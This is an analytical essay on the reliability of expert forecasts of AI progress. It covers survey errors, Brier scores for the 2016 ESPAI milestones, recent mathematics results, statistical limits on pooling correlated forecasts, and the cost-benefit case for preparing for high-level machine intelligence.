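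Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people predict AI will arrive just before their own death, when it could still save them. In the 55 cases where they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, on either side. In Armstrong's blog post, 6 of 37 did (16%). If dates were spread evenly over sixty years, 17% would fall in a ten-year window, so there is no sign of the law.

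### The misread column

The 2012 paper concluded that experts predicted no differently from non-experts. Of 62 predictions labeled "expert", 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with 13 of 33 (39%) labeled "non-expert".

This comparison was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether the predictor was an expert. It had a column for how the predictor had reached the date, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. That entry seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons for their date, as well as laypeople who relied on experts. It appeared 62 times, the same as the number of supposed experts, so an AI researcher who gave an argument for a date counted as a non-expert. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and three others were in both groups, because they had made several predictions and explained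 only some of them.

Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. He had coded the data one way, and a misunderstanding about what the entries meant carried through to the paper. He added that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

Armstrong then counted again, this time dividing the predictors by field:

| Group | Predicted a wait of 10–25 years | Predicted a wait of more than 75 years |
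|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AGI researchers predicted a short wait for general-purpose AI twice as often as other AI researchers did. The conference polls showed the same pattern. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse" and thought that every group except "everyone else" still favored waits of 10 to 25 years.

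The correction does not affect the overall cluster of 34 predictions or the test of the Maes-Garreau law, since neither depends on who was an expert. It removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't show that experts are accurate, because a group can differ from laypeople and still be wrong. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh had also judged expert timelines to be poor in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), two years before Grace found the error.

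### The 2016 milestones after six years

ESPAI allows a better test, because everyone forecast the same described tasks. Grace and colleagues noted when they published the 2016 round that many of its 32 milestones should be reached within a decade, which would help show how reliable the experts were. The aggregate forecasts gave 20 of the 32 at least an even chance of being reached by mid-2026.

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) did an early check of the forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. In the survey, a task can count as feasible up to a year before anyone achieves it, so Levermore compared the tasks AI had publicly achieved by then with the forecasts for five and a half years. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of the tasks, and thought the true number was probably between 7 and 15. The experts' probabilities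 added up to an expected total of about 9.

He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error:

B = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

The experts scored 0.19. Levermore soon changed his verdict on two milestones, beating top players at the strategy game StarCraft 2 and explaining a program's moves in a game, which raised the score to 0.21. The experts would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every wait to be one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every wait to be shorter by the same factor. The 2016 respondents therefore seem to have judged the general pace well. When Levermore randomly reassigned the dates among the milestones, the score was 0.31,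 so the respondents also had some idea of which tasks would come first.

However, 0.21 is a modest achievement, because someone who knew only that ten of the 32 would be met could have matched it by giving each one a 31% chance. Nobody knew that total in advance, and Levermore's method was slightly unfair to the experts because it rounded their probabilities down.

Despite the close match between nine and ten, Levermore also found that AI had moved faster than forecast in writing and coding, and slower in robotics and game playing. OpenAI released GPT-4 two weeks after he published, and he decided not to rescore the milestones.

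The later surveys can't show which milestones have been met. Grace and colleagues kept the 2016 tasks in the 2023 survey even if AI had arguably achieved them already. The gamma curves used to estimate the dates start at 0% on the day of the survey, so they always give a future date, even for a task that most respondents think is finished. This may partly explain why 15 of 18 milestones had later dates in 2022 and 2023 than in 2016. Those shifts alone don't show that the 2016 dates were too early.

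### Eight milestones in 2026

The table gives the date by which the aggregate forecast put the chance of each event at 50%. The verdicts in the last column are judgments, and several depend on how strictly one reads the wording.

| Milestone | Round | Even chance by | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | Probably met in 2019 |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players in half of games | 2016 | 2022 | Unclear |
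| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Missed its date |
| Write a high-grade history essay for high school | 2016 | 2026 | Met about three years early |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Probably met |
| Fine-tune an open language model without help | 2023 | 2028 or earlier | Probably met |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2016; 2023 | 2059; 2045 | Partly shown |
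| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | Claimed; awaiting verification |

In 2019 the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker. It did not enter the World Series of Poker, but the poker milestone requires only that a program play well enough to win it. The same year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the highest league in StarCraft 2 and ranked above 99.8% of players, though that is not the same as beating the best of them. It also received data about the game rather than the video of the screen that the StarCraft milestone specifies. Whether AlphaStar met the milestone depends on how strictly it is judged, which may be why Levermore had trouble with it.

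Experts expected robots to fold laundry as fast as shop employees by early 2022, but robots were still far slower then. They expected AI to be able to write an essay by early 2026, but ChatGPT could write a passable one in late 2022.

The evidence is indirect for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. By April 2026, the best AI systems succeeded at 80% of software tasks that take a skilled person three hours. Improving a small open model's score on one test often takes a skilled person about that long.

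### The mathematics milestones

Armstrong and Sotala distinguished progress that requires mostly work and money, which they thought people could predict fairly well, from progress that requires new ideas. Their example of the second kind was solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. They observed that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve such a problem. ESPAI's respondents had to predict when a machine would do so, which added to the difficulty.

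In October 2023, survey respondents' combined forecast was 22 years until AI could prove publishable theorems and 27 until it could solve a long-standing open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives a median of about 2054 for the open problem in the December 2024 round. Respondents in that round put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2042, so they expected machines to do every human task about twelve years before solving a famous open problem. The two dates can be consistent, because human workers hardly ever solve such problems either.

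In September 2026, less than two years after that survey, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved it, but that the proof still lacks formal validation, which could take several years. He adds that AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

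Those other results are also at different stages of checking. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned of possible errors in the results it had not formalized. Formalizing a proof means writing it in a language such as Lean so that software can check every step. The software cannot check whether the formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, so people still have to do that.

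A model can meet the milestone without solving Navier–Stokes. Grace and colleagues asked for a solution to any one of a list of long-standing problems, so a single verified proof from the rest of the collection might be enough. The model must also have worked "without more input from humans", and checking this requires evidence of how the proof was produced. If one of the 2026 proofs meets both conditions, the milestone came 24 years before its forecast date.

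The wording for publishable theorems is stricter in one way, because the system must come up with the theorems itself as well as prove them routinely. Hundreds of solved problems are good evidence that a system can prove theorems routinely, but other people posed those problems. It will also be unclear how many of the papers are good enough for the best journals until journals have reviewed a fair number of them.

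The Putnam contest is an easier case because its problems have known solutions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and a system that can also settle open research questions can almost certainly match the best undergraduates on the Putnam. The 2016 respondents gave AI an even chance of doing so only by 2050.

### Forecasts for a fixed date

Forecasts of a test score on a given date are usually easier to check than forecasts of milestones whose wording is open to argument. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025, nearly four times the superforecasters' 2.3%. AI did reach gold by then, so the experts' forecast gets a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' gets 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Still, an event with an 8.6% chance should happen about once in twelve times, so this question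 alone can't prove that either group was badly calibrated.

LEAP's panelists have made the same kind of error on more questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Todd, who writes about AI and joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, reaches a similar conclusion from 18 months of forecasts. His comparison includes his own forecasts. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

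| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
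| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The revenue figures are annualized, meaning they show what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most panelists', so the typical panelist missed by even more.

In his view, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. He thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic. He writes that someone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would "have done pretty well".

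This assessment is more generous to the leaders than it sounds. An error that is small in months can be large in proportion, since an 18-month wait is three times as long as a six-month one. Leaders also make many remarks but few formal forecasts, so a reviewer can choose which remarks to count. For instance, Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit for it, but when leaders make many bold predictions, some will come true by luck.

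Todd also had a position to defend, because he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and been accused of believing company hype. However, he is open about his own misses, such as giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve a major open problem by December 2027. Of his five LEAP forecasts, two were much too slow and three were within his stated range, although his median of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high.

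He also compares events with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion. But the project estimates that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

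### Why early arrivals are easier to count

Some of the apparent pessimism in these results comes from the time at which people do the scoring. Suppose that experts forecast 100 milestones, each with a median wait of 20 years, and that their forecasts are perfectly calibrated. On the simple curve used in earlier sections, AI will meet 16 of the milestones in the first five years:

100 × (1 − 2^(−5/20)) ≈ 16

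Suppose experts make sound forecasts for 100 milestones, giving each an even chance of being met within 20 years, and 16 are met in the first five. Those 16 will have come at least 15 years earlier than forecast, but none of the other 84 can count as late for another 15 years. A reviewer who lists only the milestones already met will therefore report that the experts were too pessimistic every time. After 20 years, 50 milestones will have arrived early, and only then can the reviewer start counting late ones.

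A fair midway score compares the number of milestones met with the number the forecasts implied by that date, which is 16 against 16 in this example. Levermore made the same kind of comparison and found ten against nine. His result can still change as more dates pass. In 2023 the unmet Putnam milestone counted in the experts' favor, because they had given it a low probability of being met in the first few years, but by 2026 it probably counted against them.

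On the same curve, a median wait of 27 years implies about a 7% chance of meeting a milestone within the first three years, and a median wait of 22 years implies about 9%. If both mathematics milestones turn out to have been met, that would be strong evidence that respondents underestimated AI in mathematics. But the two results would count as little more than one surprise, because the same ability accounts for both.

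People also remember the most dramatic case when they judge old forecasts. In the 2023 round, six of the 39 tasks had a median forecast of more than ten years. If each independently had an 8% chance of being achieved within three years, the chance that at least one would be achieved that soon would be 1 − 0.92⁶, or 39%. An article about only whichever task was achieved first would make the forecasts look worse than a full count of all 39.

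Todd's table has a milder form of this problem. He published it in October 2026, when forecasts for the end of the year could already have proved too low but not yet too high. His own revenue forecast is an example. The problem does not explain the largest misses. On both FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, the score at the end of 2025 was higher than he had forecast for a year later. The deadline for the question about work tasks had passed, so forecasts could have proved too high or too low, and the result was again higher than most people expected.

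### From a test score to a date for HLMI

Even if forecasters have been too slow on benchmarks, that doesn't show how to correct their HLMI date of 2042, or whether to correct it at all. Two corrections based on FrontierMath give dates ten years apart. AI came close to the score Todd forecast for 2030 more than three years early, and taking three years off 2042 gives 2039. But Todd made that forecast in August 2025, so AI took only about a quarter of the time he had allowed. Cutting the 18 years between the 2024 ESPAI and 2042 to a quarter gives 2029.

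A forecaster can also get a benchmark wrong by misjudging how test scores grow, and might still have a good estimate for HLMI. Todd explains that he had treated a rise from 10% to 12% as what naturally follows a rise from 2% to 4%. If scores double at regular intervals, they go from 4% to 8% to 16%, so a system can seem stuck near the bottom of a test for a long time and then pass most of it within a year or two. Todd also assumed that AI progress, which had sped up in 2024, might return to its older, slower trend. It didn't, and this error matters more for long-range dates.

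Benchmarks also cover the kind of work at which AI has improved fastest. Their problems are self-contained and a computer can check the answers, so it is easy to train AI on similar ones. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the kind of work that AI takes longest to learn. In 2023 Levermore found that progress had been slower than forecast in robotics and faster than forecast in writing. A few more years of rapid progress in mathematics would bring HLMI closer only if mathematics, or something that improves along with it, were holding HLMI back.

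Some evidence suggests that skill on tests carries over to harder work. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. In mathematics the gap turned out to be small, as AI went from high FrontierMath scores to open research problems within months. The mathematics results don't show whether the gap is equally small in fields where nobody can check an answer by computer, such as managing a company or caring for a patient.

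## What can expert opinion show about when the system will be built?

The 2024 ESPAI is good evidence that published AI researchers, taken together, gave HLMI an even chance by 2042. We need a further argument to conclude that 2042 is about right, because a group can sincerely hold a view and be wrong. If most stockbrokers told a pollster that share prices would rise next year, we could believe that they expected a rise without being confident that it would happen.

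The argument from opinion to fact has three premises:

1. AI researchers know things about AI that most people don't.
2. What they know helps them judge when HLMI will be feasible.
3. Their individual mistakes largely cancel out in the average.

If all three are true, the combined date should be more accurate than an outsider's guess or a typical researcher's, but it could still be decades off.

### What do researchers know?

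Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents are familiar with the technology and how it has progressed. People who publish at the leading conferences know which methods failed and why, and they notice sooner than a layperson when a test was too easy.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought such knowledge did not support talk of imminent superintelligence. He declined to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire and told them that such talk "shows no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". Later progress has made his description of AI as a series of failures look wrong. But researchers could understand existing systems well and still not know what a general-purpose system would require, since nobody had built one at the time of the surveys.

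### Does that knowledge help with dates?

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions under which intuitions deserve trust. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. The two psychologists agreed on these conditions even though Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in judgment and Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds.

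Nurses in intensive care can meet both conditions. Some can tell that a newborn has an infection before the blood test comes back, because early signs exist and the nurses have seen many sick infants. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it. People without skill often feel just as sure as people with it, so a feeling of certainty is not a reliable sign of skill.

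Forecasts of HLMI clearly fail the condition about feedback. A few researchers have seen their predicted dates pass, but nobody has been able to compare a forecast with HLMI's actual arrival. It is harder to judge whether progress toward HLMI is regular, because the computing power that developers use has grown fairly steadily, but the discovery of a missing method follows no known schedule.

Kahneman and Klein also describe "fractionated expertise", in which the same professional is skilled at one task and unskilled at a related one. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and auditors may be better at checking accounts receivable than at spotting fraud. A machine-learning researcher who predicts whether a new training method will work may find out within weeks, but gets no such feedback on predictions about dates decades away. Success at the short-term task can make people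 overconfident about the long-term one.

These conditions apply to intuition. The reliability of a date calculated from measured trends depends on the calculation. But ESPAI takes about 15 minutes, and few respondents had thought extensively about timing beforehand, so most of their dates were probably intuitions.

The best-known evidence on expert forecasts comes from politics. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts for a book he published in 2005. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the experts were overconfident and had difficulty beating even simple statistical models. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* (Collins) reports that the economist Bryan Caplan considers the test too harsh because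 the questions were hard and the limited answer options helped random guessing.

Kahneman and Klein concluded from Tetlock's results that long-term political forecasting is impossible. Tetlock does not go that far. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) note that Tetlock's book had no data on whether forecasts beyond three or five years are futile. They therefore scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change.

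The study was small and rushed, and it measured expertise crudely, so it shows only that long-range forecasting is not always hopeless. Like a nuclear program, HLMI is a technical project that takes money and skilled people. But nuclear specialists could study countries that had already succeeded, and no one has built HLMI yet. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues also chose events that had happened at a modest, known rate, and HLMI has no such rate.

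A good long-range forecaster has been compared to a structural engineer, who can say how the slope and soil type affect the risk of a house sliding down a hill, but not when it will slide. AI researchers may have similar knowledge. They might be right that a particular advance made HLMI more likely within 20 years, yet be poor at predicting the year it will arrive.

*How feasible is long range forecasting*, a study for the grantmaking organization Open Philanthropy, found that we can learn little from past long-range forecasts in other fields, because they were often too vague to check and seldom stated a degree of confidence. ESPAI does better on both points, but the main dates it forecasts are still in the future.

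### Do the mistakes cancel?

Suppose that respondent i's date misses the true one by

eᵢ = c + dᵢ

Here c is an error that everyone shares, and dᵢ is a personal error. The personal errors are independent and average out to zero across the field. If their standard deviation is s, the typical error of an average of n answers is

√(c² + s²/n)

Surveying more people shrinks the part with s but leaves c unchanged. The table assumes a shared error of 10 years and personal errors of typically 30 years.

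| Respondents | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31.6 years |
| 10 | 13.8 years |
| 100 | 10.4 years |
| 1,714 (HLMI question, 2023) | 10.0 years |

Increasing the sample from one respondent to 100 removes two thirds of the error, but adding another 1,600 removes almost none. ESPAI averages probabilities instead of dates, but the same formula applies with c and s in percentage points.

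The spread of the answers gives an estimate of s but not of c, because a shared error moves every answer by the same amount and doesn't change the distances between them. We therefore can't infer the size of c from how closely researchers agree.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, make the same point in another way: a set of dependent sources is worth only a smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, where the errors of any two experts have the same correlation ρ, the equivalent number is

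n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If c varies from one question to another with a typical size of 10 years, the errors in the table have a correlation of 10²/(10² + 30²), or 0.1. At that correlation, 1,714 researchers provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and a million would provide no more. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of HLMI, so the figure of ten researchers is only an illustration.

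Researchers can easily share errors because they read the same papers, use the same AI systems and listen to the same famous colleagues. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues acknowledge that expert communities are prone to groupthink and fads, and that experts have career reasons to exaggerate the importance of their subject. In AI, such exaggeration would make the predicted dates too early, while fear of sounding like a science-fiction enthusiast would make them too late. Both pressures can change with fashion.

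In 2016, the average forecasts of respondents who had studied in Asia and those who had studied in North America were 44 years apart. Both groups could read the same research, yet at least one was far from the truth on average, which shows how large an error a group can share. Surveying more people from the same region would not have corrected that error.

How to combine forecasts also depends on whether the forecasters share evidence. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each finds independent evidence that justifies 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Someone with both pieces of evidence should multiply the odds, which gives 49 to 9, or 84%, so the average of 70% is too cautious. If both people got their evidence from the same paper, 70% is correct.

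Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, used this idea in a forecasting tournament that the American intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report that an algorithm pushing the average closer to 0% or 100% was 35% more accurate than plain averaging. The team could check that the adjustment helped because the tournament's questions had answers within a couple of years. AI Impacts can't check this for HLMI, and if researchers mostly rely on the same evidence, the adjustment would only exaggerate their common error.

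Methods tested in the tournament might also improve the individual answers. Training in how to avoid common biases made forecasters about 10% more accurate, and working in teams or prediction markets added a similar amount. ESPAI respondents answer alone and without training. Teamwork would have a drawback in a survey, though, because people who discuss their forecasts may come to share their mistakes.

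### Do explicit models avoid the problem?

A model that calculates a date has an advantage over a survey, because anyone can inspect its assumptions. Grace and colleagues list the median dates that a 2023 review gave for several such models:

| Model | What it projects | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computing power, compared with estimates based on brains and evolution | 2052 |
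| Whole brain emulation | Technology for copying a brain in software | 2064 |
| Semi-informative priors | Success rates of comparable research goals | After 2100 |
| Insight-based model | The pace of major discoveries | After 3000 |

The Direct Approach, which also starts from computing power, gave a date of 2036. Although some of these dates are for transformative AI and others for AGI, the choice of model affects the date at least as much as the wording of a survey question does.

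The models differ so much because each depends on a judgment that its data can't settle. A chart of computing power shows when developers will have a certain amount, but a forecaster has to decide how much is enough. To use a base rate, a forecaster has to decide which past projects resemble general-purpose AI. Powered flight succeeded after a long series of failures, while commercial fusion power still doesn't exist after decades of work, so the two suggest very different waits.

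Surveys can help with these judgments. Grace and colleagues projected a 19-year wait by extrapolating a trend from respondents' estimates of past progress, so their data were opinions. The projection ignores acceleration, although 60% of the 2023 respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers and 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

A survey adds whatever researchers know that forecasting models leave out, such as an ability that today's methods seem unable to produce. It adds little where respondents are only repeating a trend they have seen on a chart. In that case, treating the survey and the chart as separate evidence for the same date counts the trend twice.

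The same caution applies to agreement between forecasts based on judgment. The judgment-based forecasts that Grace and colleagues list from 2021 to 2023 fall between 2039 and 2060, except for ESPAI's much later dates for FAOL (2164 and 2116). Without those two, the dates are much closer together than the models' dates. This may be because human judgment is steadier than any single model, but the forecasters may also have read one another's work.

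### What can rough answers still show?

Katja Grace argues in the AI Impacts FAQ that researchers are worth listening to even though their forecasts are probably unreliable. One of her two reasons is that policy is based on guesses anyway, so a survey only has to be better than the guess it replaces. A combined forecast that was ten years off because the respondents shared an error would still be useful to a government that had assumed the system would not be built this century.

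The reply does not apply to every use of the number. A minister who has planned for a wide range of dates may do worse if she reads "2042" and then prepares only for that year. Grace avoids this mistake because she thinks the forecasts justify urgent, more thorough analysis, not action on the exact figures.

Her other reason is that surveys refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried about it, even if the researchers' worries turn out to be wrong. In 2023, 38% of the 2,704 people who answered a question about the long-run effects of HLMI gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. That is about 1,030 published researchers. Even if every author who ignored the invitation saw no danger, these 1,030 would be more than 5% of everyone AI Impacts reached.

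Of those who answered the 2023 question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in years, half, or around 400 people, gave at least an even chance that it would be built within 20 years. Non-response bias can make this group look like a larger share of the field than it is, but the group still exists.

Informed people took the prospect seriously as early as 1972. In a poll that year, quoted by Müller and Bostrom, Michie asked computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming".

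### How precise must a date be to justify preparation?

Müller and Bostrom offer two versions of an argument for preparing. The first uses their survey, in which experts thought superintelligence was likely to follow within a few decades and gave a 31% chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Müller and Bostrom consider this reason enough to study the possible effects beforehand. The second, more modest version uses no survey figures. They know of no compelling reason to think that AI progress will stop or that superintelligent systems will be good for humanity, so they conclude that people should investigate the risks.

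The modest version of the argument avoids every problem with expert forecasts, but it doesn't include a timeline. Its premises would be just as true if superintelligence were 300 years away, in which case most of the work could wait. Justifying work now requires at least a rough estimate of how soon superintelligence might be built.

How rough the idea can be depends on the cost of preparing. Let p be the chance that the machine arrives within the period that matters, B the benefit of being prepared if it does, and C the cost. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, preparation is worthwhile if

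p × B > C, or p > C/B

Suppose a research program costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm if HLMI arrived within 20 years. The program is worthwhile if the chance of HLMI arriving in that time is above 1%. In the 2023 ESPAI, different wordings of the question gave median chances of 50%, 30%, less than 10%, and 2%. Even 2% is enough to justify the program, so the disagreement doesn't affect this decision, although it makes the estimated date nearly useless.

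A much more expensive measure, such as a long delay of useful AI products, might cost $20 billion for the same benefit, which would raise the threshold to 20%. The answers about tasks are above that threshold but the answers about occupations are not, so the decision depends on which wording one trusts. Surveys are fairly good support for cheap preparation, but they are too inconsistent to be the only basis for deciding on expensive measures.

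Strong distrust of experts doesn't much change the conclusion about the cheap research program. Someone might think there is only a one in ten chance that the 30% figure is right, and that otherwise HLMI certainly won't arrive in time. The overall chance would still be 3%, three times the threshold. Rejecting the program because of timing requires confidence that the chance is below 1%, which is also a long-range forecast and needs evidence just as the experts' forecasts do.

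Critics would do better to question the benefit of early research than the probability. Research done too early may address the wrong kind of machine. Computer scientists who had started work on AI risk in 1972 would have had to guess what the systems of the 2020s would be like, and much of their effort might have been wasted. If waiting ten years would make the research far more useful, it can be right to wait even when the probability is well above the threshold.

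Whether waiting is safe depends on how long the preparation takes and how soon the machine might arrive. If the necessary research takes 15 years and the median date is 18 years away, there is little time to spare, and none if the machine arrives well before the median. The early part of the probability curve therefore matters most for this decision, but a minority of respondents can largely determine it.
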